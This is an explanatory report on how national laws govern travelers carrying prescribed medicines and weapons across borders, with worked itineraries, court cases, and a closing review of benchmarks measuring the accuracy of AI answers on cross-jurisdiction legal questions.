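UN bodies have tried to make the national rules more alike. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published guidelines that include a standard certificate for patients who travel. Its *Model form of a certificate for the carrying by travellers under treatment* identifies the doctor and the patient, and recommends that each certificate be valid for three months. According to Oscar's *Travelling with Medications*, a British advice page, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the treaties, suggests that travelers be allowed enough for personal use, usually up to one month. It also suggests a doctor's letter or prescription for narcotic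 medicines.

The INCB publishes national rules on its website, but only if governments send them in. According to the United Nations (2004), the Commission strongly encouraged governments to do so, and the INCB repeated the request in its annual reports for 2001 to 2003. Oscar complains that some countries have still sent nothing, that many entries are vague and that most differ from the INCB's suggestions. An AI system that treats the one-month guideline as a worldwide rule would therefore be wrong about many countries.

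A standard certificate helps because a customs officer in Tokyo can't easily tell whether a letter from a clinic in Ohio is genuine. It does not help if the two countries' laws on the medicine differ, because the officer must refuse a substance that Japanese law prohibits even if they believe the letter.

### Three ADHD medicines in Japan

Japan has different rules for different stimulants used to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare sorts controlled medicines into categories, each with its own procedure.

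| Medicine | Active ingredient | Category in Japan | What a traveler may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adderall | Amphetamine | Stimulant | She may not bring it, even with a prescription |
| Vyvanse, sold elsewhere as Elvanse | Lisdexamfetamine | Stimulants' raw material | She may bring it with permission obtained in advance |
| Ritalin, Concerta | Methylphenidate | Psychotropic | She may bring a limited amount without permission |

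So "Can I take my ADHD medicine to Japan?" has three correct answers. Japan admits Vyvanse (lisdexamfetamine) with a permit, even though the body converts it into dexamphetamine, which Japan prohibits. A model that reasoned from pharmacology could easily conclude that Vyvanse is banned too.

To get that permit, a traveler applies to the Narcotics Control Department responsible for her arrival airport at least 14 days before she travels. She sends an application form, photographs of the package and a medical certificate less than three months old. The certificate must give a specific reason for the treatment, and the ministry rejects phrases such as "for personal use". The Tokyo office does not accept last-minute applications for any reason.

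Japan also requires permission to take leftover medicine out, so she should apply for export at the same time. Even with the permit, she has to carry the medicine herself and can't mail it or put it in her husband's bag. Daily Passport, a travel site, recounts that Julie Hamp, an American executive at Toyota, was arrested in Japan in 2015 after receiving a package that contained oxycodone. Prosecutors released her without charge after almost three weeks, but by then she had resigned.

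Methylphenidate, a psychotropic, is easier to carry across the border. The ministry sets an amount for each psychotropic, and a traveler who stays within it needs neither a permit nor a doctor's certificate under the narcotics law. Above that amount, or for an injection, she needs a doctor's certificate that names her illness and explains why she needs the drug.

Japan also limits ordinary prescription medicines. A traveler may bring a one-month supply without paperwork from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, according to the ministry's *Information for those who are bringing medicines for personal use into Japan*. To bring more, she must get an import certificate before she leaves home. This certificate, formerly called the Yakkan Shoumei, is now called the Yunyu Kakunin-sho, according to the Embassy of Japan's *Bringing Medications into Japan*. It is different from the narcotics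 permit, so a model that told a Vyvanse user to get a "Yakkan Shoumei" would send her to the wrong office with the wrong form.

### Conflicting rules for the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) also controls many medicines, but its official guidance conflicts on what visitors must do. The health ministry (MoHAP)'s *Issue of Permit to Import Medicines for Personal Use* describes the permit as optional for travelers. They may bring up to three months' supply of a controlled medicine. If they have no permit, they must declare the medicine on arrival and show a prescription and a medical report.

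The UAE Embassy in Washington gives stricter advice. Its *Bringing medication into the UAE* tells all travelers with controlled medicines to apply before the trip. A list from the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs allows smaller amounts of some narcotics, up to what the traveler needs for the stay or for one month, whichever is less, with an attested medical report. It prohibits other narcotics.

The responsible agency has also changed. The health ministry (MoHAP) began transferring services to the Emirates Drug Establishment (EDE) on 29 December 2025, according to a ministry notice, and the ministry's list of transferred services includes this permit. The ministry's description of the permit as optional predates the transfer. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Service Fees* (2025) exempts passengers' own medicines from the import fee, within quantities and conditions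 that the EDE decides, so the three-month limit may not last.

The ministry's account is more detailed and is probably the better guide to the 2025 rule. But a traveler gains little by relying on it. The permit was free under the ministry, and in a dispute at the airport she could lose the medicine or be detained. She should apply to the EDE in advance, carry no more than a month's supply if that covers her trip, and bring the prescription and an attested medical report. An AI answer based on only one of these sources would leave out the disagreement between them.

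A traveler should also check medicines that her own country doesn't control. Emirates 24/7 reported in 2018 that the UAE had added atomoxetine, a non-stimulant ADHD medicine, to its controlled list. Atomoxetine isn't a controlled substance in the United States, so an American may have no reason to suspect a problem. The Emirates Drug Establishment (EDE) can confirm whether it is still on the UAE list.

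### Singapore and the Schengen area

According to the Health Sciences Authority's *Travelling with medications to Singapore*, travelers need approval to bring in medicines that contain listed controlled substances and should apply at least two weeks before arrival. Even with approval, nobody may bring more than three months' supply of any medicine.

The approval covers only the arrival date on the application. A traveler who moves her flight from Friday to Saturday has to apply again. She doesn't need to declare an approved medicine at customs, but must keep the approval email and supporting documents ready. In Japan, by contrast, she has to show her permit to a customs officer.

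Singapore also prohibits some products because of their form or origin. Medicines in chewing gum are illegal to bring in, and so are nicotine patches and lozenges bought abroad. A smoker trying to quit could therefore lose her patches, though she can buy approved products in Singapore after seeing a pharmacist.

The Schengen area, a group of European countries that have mostly abolished checks at their shared borders, comes closest to mutual recognition. Article 75 of the 1990 convention implementing the Schengen agreement lets residents carry controlled medicines between member countries with a certificate issued or authenticated by an authority in the country where they live. Each certificate covers one medicine for up to 30 days.

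Who can get this certificate depends on where they live. An American who lives in Berlin can get one for a trip to Madrid, but a German who lives in Boston can't, because no American authority issues them. Before flying to Madrid, the German should ask the Spanish authorities what they require. Schengen countries can accept each other's certificates because they share a form and know which offices issue it. A worldwide system would need both, and much more agreement about which medicines are acceptable.

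### An arrest in Egypt

In October 2017 officials at Hurghada airport in Egypt found 290 tablets of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in the suitcase of Laura Plummer, a British tourist. She said they were for her Egyptian partner, who had back pain. A court sentenced her to three years in prison that December, and she served 13 months, according to Daily Passport.

Neither UN convention listed tramadol at the time, so anyone who checked only the treaties would have found no restriction. Egypt controlled the drug strictly because many people there misused it, and a traveler who brought it in could go to prison. Japan's health ministry notes that tramadol is not a narcotic, so the same tablets would not need a narcotics permit there.

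Plummer's tablets were for someone else, which exceptions for personal use generally do not cover, so the case is a poor guide to what happens to patients who carry their own medicine. Singapore allows travelers to carry medicines prescribed to an immediate family member, but an unmarried partner may not count as one.

Long prison terms are probably rare. *Medicines and travel*, from the British travel health source TravelHealthPro, reports that countries have imprisoned travelers "on rare occasions" over drugs that were illegal at the destination or in a transit country. Delay and confiscation are more likely, but confiscation can be serious for someone who can't safely stop taking the medicine.

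### Prescribed cannabis

Many countries that let travelers bring in morphine with a permit do not let them bring in cannabis at all. The 1961 treaty covers cannabis and has no exception for travelers, so whether a patient may carry it depends entirely on the law of each country she enters.

On 17 February 2022, Russian customs officers at Sheremetyevo airport found vape cartridges with less than a gram of cannabis oil in the luggage of Brittney Griner, an American basketball player. A doctor in Arizona had recommended cannabis for her chronic pain, and her lawyers gave the court his letter. She pleaded guilty but said she had packed the cartridges by mistake. In August the court sentenced her to nine years in prison for smuggling and possession, and she lost her appeal in October. Russia released her on 8 December in exchange for Viktor Bout, an arms dealer imprisoned in the United States.

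Her sentence is weak evidence of what an ordinary tourist would receive, because Russia invaded Ukraine a week after her arrest and the US government classified her as wrongfully detained. But the case does show how little the doctor's letter could help her. It might have persuaded the judge that she used cannabis for pain, but Russian law had no exception for that use.

Singapore prohibits cannabis medicines even for passengers who never leave the transit area. Canada bans taking cannabis across its border, even for medical patients, so a Canadian patient can break the law before reaching another country. Within the Schengen area, some patients travel with prescribed cannabis and a certificate, but they should first ask whether the destination accepts the certificate.

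Products that aren't intoxicating can also be restricted. According to Japan Travel's *Guide to Bringing Medicines Into Japan (2026)*, Japan still allows cannabidiol (CBD) if it contains no THC, but it restricts cannabinol (CBN), which shops there used to sell as a sleep aid. Someone who asks an AI about "CBD gummies" should give the full ingredient list, since some sleep gummies contain both CBD and CBN.

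### From New York to Tokyo, with a stop in Dubai

A Brazilian citizen who lives in New York takes one 50 mg capsule of Vyvanse a day. She will leave on 3 March 2027, change planes in Dubai without leaving the airport, and land in Tokyo on 5 March. After two weeks she will fly back through Dubai, spend two nights in a hotel there, and reach New York on 22 March. She plans to pack 24 capsules, enough for the trip and a few days' delay.

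| Leg | Rule | Authority | What she needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving New York | She may take a lawfully prescribed medicine for her own use | US Customs and Border Protection, under Drug Enforcement Administration rules | The original pharmacy container |
| Changing planes in Dubai | She needs no prior approval if she stays inside the airport | UAE authorities at the airport | Her prescription, which the health ministry recommends |
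| Arriving in Tokyo | She needs permission in advance | Narcotics Control Department for the arrival airport | An import certificate, which she shows at customs |
| Leaving Tokyo | She needs permission in advance for leftover capsules | The same department | An export certificate, which she shows at customs |
| Two nights in Dubai | Official sources disagree on whether she needs a permit | Emirates Drug Establishment | A permit, her prescription and an attested medical report |
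| Returning to New York | She may bring back what remains and must declare it | US Customs and Border Protection | The original container with its pharmacy label |

She should send the Japanese application first, with the export form, by 17 February, because it has the earliest firm deadline. On the export form, she has to say whether she is leaving Japan to go home or to another country, and the second answer is more accurate because she is staying at a hotel in Dubai. Before she applies to the EDE, she should ask how the UAE classifies lisdexamfetamine, and treat it as controlled until she has an answer.

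Dubai appears twice in the table because the two stops have different rules. On the way out she stays inside the airport, but on the way back she enters the country with the capsules. If she missed her connection on the way out and the airline put her in a hotel in the city, she would enter the country then too, so she should also carry her medical report on the outward flight. Singapore lets a passenger on a layover enter the country without approval if she leaves the medicine in the transit area.

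Travelers can easily forget about the trip home, because they tend to assume that they can bring back whatever they took out. American rules generally allow this for medicines dispensed in the United States. But if she ran out in Tokyo and a Japanese doctor prescribed more, she would face a limit, because a US resident may bring back at most 50 dosage units, such as tablets or capsules, of controlled medicines obtained abroad.

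If she took Adderall, she could not legally bring it to Tokyo, and no document would change that. *Traveling Abroad with Medicine*, an archived CDC page, advises patients whose medicine is banned at their destination to discuss another medicine or destination with their doctor. Patients with ADHD should have that conversation months ahead, since a new medicine may take time to adjust and may not work as well. If she took methylphenidate, she would probably not need a Japanese permit for a 24-day supply, provided the total was within Japan's limit.

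### The facts an AI system needs

A message such as "Flying to Tokyo via Dubai next month, can I bring my ADHD meds?" leaves out most of what determines the answer. A model would need to find out:

- The active ingredient. Japan's list contains no brand names, and TravelHealthPro warns that medicines with similar names may have different ingredients abroad.
- The form, strength and total quantity. "A bottle" might hold two weeks' supply or three months' supply, and Japan treats injections differently from tablets.
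- Every stop, and whether the traveler will leave the airport there. *Traveling Abroad with Medicine* advises checking with the embassies of countries on the way as well as the destination's.
- The dates of each arrival and departure. Japan usually asks for 14 days' notice, but its offices close over the New Year, so anyone arriving on 4 January 2027 must apply by 7 December, four weeks earlier.
- Who will take the medicine and who will carry it.
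- Where the traveler lives and who prescribed the medicine, because these facts determine which documents she can get.

The model does best to ask about the ingredient first, because the answer may make other questions unnecessary. If a traveler says "Adderall," the model can tell her that she can't take it into Japan, whatever her travel dates or dose.

Citizenship is not on the list because border rules on medicines usually depend on what the traveler is carrying. None of the requirements in the table mentions Brazil. An American, a Kenyan or a Korean with the same place of residence, prescription and flights would need the same papers, though Korean law on drug use abroad might also apply to the Korean.

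Nationality and residence sometimes matter. The UAE permit is optional for visitors with up to three months' supply but mandatory for citizens and residents, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *Travellers' guide to bringing medicines into UAE*. An Emirati student who flies home from New York with the same 24 capsules would therefore need the permit, even if the Brazilian did not.

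## What decides whether a traveler may carry a weapon across a border?

The law of each place a traveler enters decides whether he may have a weapon there. States and countries can ignore a permit issued elsewhere unless they have agreed to recognize it. As with medicines, the weapon and the route usually matter more than citizenship. Within the United States, the relevant border may be a state line, as with abortion.

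Not knowing the local rule rarely helps a traveler, because many weapons offences consist of having the object. New Jersey, for example, punishes anyone who "knowingly" possesses a handgun without the required permit. On the ordinary reading, a driver without a permit who knows there is a handgun in his trunk is guilty even if he has never heard of the requirement.

### What a home permit is worth in another state

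Twenty-nine American states let people carry a concealed gun without a permit, according to Land Line's *Trucker’s concealed carry case ends. Can Congress deliver a fix?* Of the other states, some recognize permits from every state, some only from certain states, and some from none.

States change their lists of recognized permits. In January 2025 two truck drivers sued Minnesota, which did not recognize their permits from Florida, Georgia and Texas. Minnesota began recognizing Texas permits during the case, and only one driver continued the suit. A federal judge dismissed his claim, reasoning that Minnesota let visitors carry guns if their home states had permit standards similar to its own. An appeals court agreed, and on 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

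Congress could require states to recognize each other's rules, but it has not done so. The *Constitutional Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or H.R. 38, would let nonresidents carry concealed guns in any state that lets its own residents do so. The bill passed a House committee and has been on the House calendar since October 2025 with no further action, according to Land Line. A narrower bill for certain members of the armed forces went to committee in May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 8855* (2026). A model that describes national reciprocity as law is therefore wrong.

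### Two rulings in Massachusetts

In September 2022, Philip Marquis had a car accident in Lowell, Massachusetts, while driving to work from his home in New Hampshire. CommonWealth Beacon reports that he told the police he had an unloaded pistol, and that Massachusetts prosecuted him for having it without a license, which he did not need in New Hampshire.

Massachusetts's highest court decided Marquis's case and that of Dean Donnell, another New Hampshire resident, on the same day in March 2025. The results differed because the state had changed its licensing law in August 2022. Donnell's case fell under the old version, which let officials refuse a license to a qualified nonresident, and the court held that this violated the constitutional right to bear arms. The court upheld the new version, which applied to Marquis and requires officials to grant a license unless the applicant is legally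 barred or "unsuitable". It would not consider whether the law had treated Marquis himself unfairly, because he had never applied for a license.

New Hampshire's attorney general, John Formella, complained that Massachusetts treats nonresidents as "second-class citizens" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). That seems overstated, since residents also need a license to carry a gun in public, as two Massachusetts assistant attorneys general point out in *Commonwealth v. Marquis & Commonwealth v. Donnell* (Gohlke and Fischer-Groban, 2025). Formella has a better point about the burden on people who cross the state line every day to work. The Supreme Court declined to review Marquis's case in January 2026, according to NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association.

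A New Hampshire commuter still needs a license in Massachusetts, but a model that retrieved only the Donnell ruling could give the opposite answer.

### The federal safe-passage rule

Federal law protects some travelers who take a gun through a state where they could not lawfully have it. The rule is section 926A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1986 and narrowed within two months. It overrides state and local law, but only if the journey meets all of these conditions:

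1. Federal law does not bar the traveler from having a gun. It bars people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives and people in the country unlawfully, among others. It also bars most foreigners on temporary visas, with exceptions such as holding a state hunting license, so here immigration status matters.
2. The purpose of the trip is lawful.
3. The traveler may lawfully possess and carry the gun in the place where the trip starts.
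4. The same is true in the place where it ends.
5. The gun is unloaded.
6. Neither the gun nor the ammunition is readily accessible, or directly accessible from the passenger compartment. If the vehicle has no separate trunk, they must be in a locked container other than the glove compartment or console.

Section 926A was little use to someone in Marquis's position because of the fourth condition. He was driving to a job in Massachusetts, where he could not lawfully carry the pistol, and the rule protects only travelers who are passing through a restrictive state.

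### A missed connection in Newark

On 31 March 2005, Gregg Revell was flying from Utah to Allentown, Pennsylvania, with a connection in Newark, New Jersey. At check-in he had declared an unloaded gun, which he packed in a locked case, with ammunition in a second locked case. His flight reached Newark late and he missed his connection. The airline replaced a later flight with a bus. Revell boarded the bus but got off when he learned that his luggage was missing, and the bus left before he found his bag. He took the bag to an airport hotel for the night and did not open the cases.

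When Revell declared the gun again the next morning, police arrested him for possessing a handgun without a New Jersey permit and for having hollow-point bullets. He spent four days in jail according to the court, or ten according to the Associated Press story in TheBlaze's *Supreme Court Denies Case of Man Arrested for Traveling With 'Legal' Gun* (2011). The prosecutor dropped the charges after four months, but Revell did not get his property back until July 2008.

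Revell sued the police and lost. In *Revell v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey*, Jordan (2010) explained for the Third Circuit that Section 926A did not protect him because the gun was readily accessible during his night at the hotel, whether or not he opened the case. Collecting the bag to put it in the trunk of a rental car would also have broken New Jersey law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unexpected Flight Delay => Hotel Stay => Criminal Prosecution for Gun Possession* (2010).

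Jordan accepted that Revell was not to blame for his situation. He suggested that stranded gun owners go to airport police or staff before collecting their luggage, explain the problem and ask them to hold the gun overnight. He conceded in a footnote that this doesn't settle what travelers should do if the police or staff refuse. The ruling fits the wording of section 926A, since a case beside a hotel bed is within easy reach of someone with the key. But the section protects air travelers poorly, because they can lose its protection when an airline loses a bag.

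The Third Circuit narrowed the protection again in *Association of New Jersey Rifle and Pistol Clubs v. Port Authority*. Rakoff (2013) read section 926A to cover only transport in a vehicle, not a person walking through an airport terminal with a gun in her luggage. He left open whether planes and trains count as vehicles. Jordan, also on the panel, agreed with the result but doubted that the text was so clearly limited to vehicles. Rakoff's reading does not protect a passenger who carries her bag from the curb to the check-in desk, though it may protect one whose checked bag stays with the airline between flights.

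### A defence that comes after the arrest

Three other travelers had trouble at New York airports, although all of them declared their guns and followed the federal rules for packing them.

John Torraco, a Florida resident, had been staying with his mother in New Jersey and was flying home from LaGuardia with a gun in October 2004. He had researched the federal procedure and believed he was complying with it, according to the trial court's opinion in *Torraco v. Port Authority of New York & New Jersey*. At the airport he cited section 926A, which the first officer did not know. A supervisor from the federal Transportation Security Administration (TSA) said that Torraco could take the gun. The police arrested him anyway, and he spent 28 hours in custody. A state court dismissed the charge after prosecutors failed to answer his argument about federal law.

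Matthew Weasner of Ohio was staying at a New Jersey hotel when he learned of a family emergency. He bought the cheapest ticket home, from an airport on Long Island, and police arrested him there. William Winstanley had a New York license and avoided arrest, but an officer wrongly thought he also needed an Arizona permit and stopped him from boarding. The next day another officer objected to his gun case. He flew three days late, partly because of the weather.

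None of the travelers could recover damages. In the Second Circuit's *Torraco v. Port Authority of New York & New Jersey* (2010), the majority held that Congress had not meant police officers to be personally liable for misapplying a rule that depends on the gun laws of at least two other states. Judge Wesley agreed with the outcome but described section 926A as a right to a defence against conviction. That is probably the most useful way to explain it to a traveler, because he may win in court months after the police have arrested him and taken his gun.

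The opinion also shows how easily a trip can fail the condition about its starting point. The relevant journeys began in New Jersey, where carrying a handgun without a permit is generally a crime, although Torraco and Weasner thought Florida and Ohio law was what mattered. New Jersey makes exceptions for keeping a gun at a residence and for moving it between residences, so Weasner's case might have depended on whether a hotel room counted as a residence.

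### From New Hampshire to Cleveland

Suppose a 30-year-old American who lives in Nashua, New Hampshire, drives to Cleveland, Ohio, for a pistol competition. He has no criminal record, and neither state requires him to have a permit. Interstate 90 takes him through Massachusetts, New York and a corner of Pennsylvania. His unloaded pistol and the ammunition are in the trunk.

| Plan | Does section 926A protect him? | Reason |
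| --- | --- | --- |
| He drives through, stopping only for fuel and food | Probably | The trip meets every condition |
| He takes the locked case into a hotel room in Syracuse, New York | Probably not | The gun is within reach overnight, as Revell's was |
| He leaves it in the trunk while he sleeps at the hotel | Unclear | Section 926A has no time limit, and neither appeals court decided this point |
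| He spends a weekend with his sister in Boston on the way | Probably not | Boston may count as a destination, and he has no Massachusetts license |
| The competition moves to Buffalo, New York | No, unless he may lawfully carry the pistol there | His trip now ends in New York |
| He crosses into Ontario to see Niagara Falls | Not in Canada | An American statute does not override Canadian law |

The *Revell* ruling does not bind courts in New York, so a judge there could view the hotel stay more leniently, but the traveler would find out only after being arrested.

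### Canada, Mexico and the European Union

If the driver from Nashua crossed into Ontario with the pistol, he would probably lose it at the border and could face charges. Canada generally does not admit visitors' handguns, and it does not accept self-defence as a reason for bringing one. Ordinary hunting rifles and shotguns are easier to bring in. An adult visitor can declare one in writing at the border and pay a fee. Once a customs officer confirms the declaration, it serves as a license for up to 60 days. Canada has banned many semi-automatic rifles that are legal in much of the United States, so the exact model matters.

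Mexico requires travelers to get a permit from its defence ministry before they arrive with guns or ammunition, and it grants permits mainly for hunting and competitions. Declaring a gun at the border does not replace the permit. In March 2014 Andrew Tahmooressi, a US Marine Corps veteran, drove into Tijuana with three guns in his truck and said he had taken a wrong turn. He spent seven months in Mexican custody before a judge released him.

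The European Firearms Pass is closer to a shared permit, but a traveler who holds one generally still needs advance consent from each EU country he enters with a gun. An EU country issues the pass to lawful gun owners who live there. It lists the owner's guns and is valid for up to five years. Hunters, sport shooters and historical re-enactors can often bring certain types of gun without that consent if they carry the pass and proof of the event, such as an invitation. Even then, a country can enforce its own ban on a particular gun or require its own authorization for it.

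An American who lives in Lyon and owns a shotgun there can apply for a European Firearms Pass, while a French citizen who lives in Ohio generally can't. The pass wouldn't allow either of them to carry a pistol for protection.

### Forgotten bullets in the Turks and Caicos Islands

A traveler can break the law by carrying ammunition even without a gun. By June 2024, police in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean, had arrested five American visitors in about six months under laws against bringing in guns or ammunition without police permission (Ebrahimji, 2024, *Turks and Caicos*). American politicians who went there to ask for the visitors' release said the visitors had brought the ammunition by mistake (CBS19 News, *Firearms law revised after multiple Americans arrested for having ammunition*).

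The minimum sentence was 12 years in prison. The Turks and Caicos Islands Government had raised it from seven, and said that smuggled guns were behind all the territory's gun crime. Judges could give less in "exceptional circumstances", and they did so for the visitors:

- Bryan Hagerich received a suspended sentence of 52 weeks and a $6,700 fine, according to WTVR. By then he had been stuck on the islands for 101 days, NBC Boston reported.
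- Tyler Wenrich was sentenced to the time he had already served and a $9,000 fine.
- Ryan Watson received a suspended sentence of 13 weeks and a $2,000 fine, or $500 for each bullet, according to WSOC-TV. A spokesman for the campaign to free him said the judge had called 12 years "arbitrary".

On 14 June 2024, a week before Watson's sentencing, the islands' legislature amended the law. Previously a judge who found exceptional circumstances could shorten the prison term but still had to impose one, along with a fine. Now the judge can choose prison, a fine or both. A defence lawyer for one of the Americans told KION that the 12-year minimum still applies in every other case.

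Several news reports got this wrong. CBS News' *Turks and Caicos revises law requiring mandatory 12-year sentence for firearm-related offenses* said the mandatory sentence no longer existed, and NBC Boston said much the same. An AI system that searches the web could easily repeat the error, especially since the false version is simpler.

In practice, a tourist with a few stray bullets seems very unlikely to get 12 years. Khamaal Collymore, a litigator at a Caribbean law firm, counts ten cases with similar outcomes and writes that exceptional circumstances have become the norm. He expects this to continue until legislators address the underlying problem. The territory has good reason to fear smuggled guns, but four loose bullets in a tourist's bag add very little to that danger. The minimum sentence is probably too high for such cases, since judges keep finding reasons to avoid it.

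Even so, a visitor can lose months and thousands of dollars. An accurate answer about the penalty must include the 12-year minimum, the exception and the sentences judges have imposed.

### Pepper spray and pocketknives

Some things that travelers carry every day count as weapons in other countries. An American student may keep pepper spray on her key ring because it is legal for adults in most of the United States. In Britain it is a prohibited weapon under the same part of the law as some firearms, and possessing it is a crime even if she never uses it. Canada prohibits sprays made for use on people but allows bear spray, so whether a can is legal may depend on its label and purpose. German shops sell pepper spray for defence against animals.

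Knife laws often depend on small mechanical details. In England a person may carry a folding pocketknife in public without a reason if the cutting edge is no longer than three inches, but needs a good reason to carry a knife of any length if the blade locks open. Germany restricts carrying knives that lock and can be opened with one hand, unless the person has a legitimate purpose. Canada prohibits knives that spring open at the press of a button or flick open with a movement of the wrist. A knife from an ordinary American camping shop could get a hiker into trouble in all three countries.

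Airport security rules are easily confused with the law at the destination. The TSA allows small cans of pepper spray and most knives in checked luggage, but only because they don't endanger the flight there. A model that answers "Can I take pepper spray to London?" with the TSA rule would tell a traveler how to pack something she should leave at home, because pepper spray is illegal in the UK.

### What a model needs to know about the trip

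"I have a carry permit. Can I take my gun on a road trip to Ohio?" omits almost everything that the answer depends on. A model would need:

- The exact item. For a gun, this includes the type and model and any ammunition or magazines. For a knife, it includes the blade length, whether it locks and how it opens.
- Every state and country on the route, with the place where this particular journey starts and ends.
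- Each overnight stop or long visit, and whether the traveler will have access to the weapon there.
- Which authority issued the permit and whether it covers residents or nonresidents, since some states recognize only one kind.
- The purpose, because hunting or a competition may qualify for permission that self-defence does not.
- The traveler's age, residence, immigration status and any criminal convictions.
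- The travel dates, so that the model can check current law and the time needed for an application.

A traveler who supplies all of this still cannot know whether his flight will be late. For an air trip with a connection in a state such as New Jersey, an answer should therefore include the advice Revell learned too late, that a stranded traveler should speak to airport police or the airline before collecting his bag.

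## How accurate are AI answers about law and travel rules, and who bears the cost of errors?

An AI answer about a trip can apply the wrong country's law, misstate the right country's law, or describe one law correctly but leave out another that also applies. The woman in London who asks about cannabis before her holiday in Vancouver could get an answer with any of these errors.

| Error | Answer she might get | Problem |
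| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong country | "Cannabis is illegal." | This is British law, and she is asking about Canada |
| Misstated law | "Adults in British Columbia may carry 60 grams in public." | The limit is 30 grams of dried cannabis |
| Omitted law | "Adults in British Columbia may carry 30 grams in public." | This is true, but Singapore can punish her for smoking it |

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because everything in the answer may be true. Researchers have also tested for them least. Audits of models' default country cover only wrong-country errors, and most legal tests name the country and then measure whether the model describes that country's law correctly.

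### One country at a time, or three at once

The newest figures come from *CrossLex*, a test of contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law in China, California and Germany. It presents 385 sets of facts that name no country and asks how the law in each place would apply to them. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China and on a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

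The questions come in three multiple-choice formats. In the single-country format, the model picks the answer for one named country. In the joint format, each option is a set of three answers, one per country, and the model picks one set. In the matching format, the model assigns each country a conclusion from a pool.

| Model | Single country | Joint | Matching | Citation score, single country |
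| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.1% | 99.4% | 51.3% | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 89.2% | 12.1% | 50.3 |

The citation score runs from 0 to 100. A model loses points for citing laws that don't support the conclusion and for leaving out laws that do.

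The near-perfect scores in the first two columns overstate the models' accuracy. Before the researchers accepted a question, three other models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) had to agree on the answer and cite the right law for it. This filter removes many of the questions that are hard for models, and two of the three are closely related to models in the table. Lawyers then reviewed the remaining questions, which makes the answer key more reliable but does not restore the hard questions that were removed.

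The matching scores are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that models know the rules but attach them to the wrong country, but GPT-5.6's results look odd for that kind of mistake. A model that swapped the Chinese and German rules would still get California right, yet GPT-5.6 rarely got just one or two of the three right. Its scores for each place imply that it got all three wrong on at least 42% of the questions, assuming the scores cover the same questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure is at least 48%. Trouble with the answer format could explain this better than confusion about law, and it would also explain why the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B did better than either model.

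Even if the true rate of confusion is closer to Claude's 13%, it matters to anyone crossing several borders. The Brazilian flying to Tokyo through Dubai needs to know the rules and which country each one comes from.

Smaller models were also much more accurate about some places than others. On single-country questions, Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% for China, 89.6% for California and 57.1% for Germany. Giving models relevant legal texts helped some of them choose the right answer but did little to raise the combined score, which also counts citations.

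### Visa and residence questions

The closest recent tests of AI answers about entry rules concern people who want to live or study in a country rather than visit it. *ImmigrationQA* (2026), a collection of 17,058 questions and answers on US immigration law, reports that general-purpose models routinely confuse similar form numbers, misstate deadlines and mix up the requirements of different visa categories. In all of these errors, the models refer to the right country's law but get its details wrong. The paper attributes the errors to training data that contains too little official guidance for such complicated procedures.

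*Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (2026) bases each question on an invented applicant's profile. The system being tested has to name the right residence permit, the documents to submit and the legal basis. A test for travelers could copy this design, with nationality, residence and route in the profile. But a complete profile hides chatbots' weakness at working out which facts are missing.

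How strictly a test grades incomplete answers also matters. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) uses questions from ApplyBoard, a company that advises students who want to study abroad, and grades answers as correct, partial or wrong. Separating partial from wrong answers is reasonable for a student who has months to ask again, but a traveler at a check-in desk may find a partial answer as useless as a wrong one.

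In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the tools often missed that rules can differ between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions. All six also wrongly suggested that passengers qualify for flight delay compensation only if the airline was at fault, which might have led a cautious reader to give up a valid claim.

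### Three cities in late 2024

*Place Matters*, an older study published in 2025, tested models that had to write out the law instead of choosing from a list. It used 100 legal problems from Reddit, divided equally between housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. Researchers removed clues to the place, then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had to answer each version, cite a law and summarize it, which produced 900 outputs. Two lawyers looked up the cited laws and compared them with the summaries.

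| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The first column includes minor errors, so it does not give the share of people who would have got bad advice. For example, one model correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, and the lawyers marked this as a minor hallucination. The column for major errors is a better guide to harm, and it shows a wider gap between Los Angeles and Sydney. The lawyers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.66), so small differences between models mean little.

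The models almost never invented a whole law, doing so in 0.5% of outputs. Their usual error was to cite a real law but get its contents or section number wrong, which is harder for a layperson to catch. They did worst on the tenancy statute of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney. They cited it 32 times and never summarized it accurately. The hallucination rate for Australia's national employment statute was 39%. The researchers suspect that models do worse on the laws of small jurisdictions because people write less about them online, but the study did not test this explanation. If it is right, a visitor to the Turks and Caicos Islands should expect worse answers than a visitor to California.

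The study also could not detect omissions. Models could reply that no written law applied, and Gemini did so in 75 of its 300 outputs, compared with 11 of 600 for the other two models combined. The hallucination rate counts those replies as free of error. Recalculating without them raises Gemini's rate from 53% to 71%. Some of the replies may have been right, but a traveler would get the same reply from a model that had overlooked a law.

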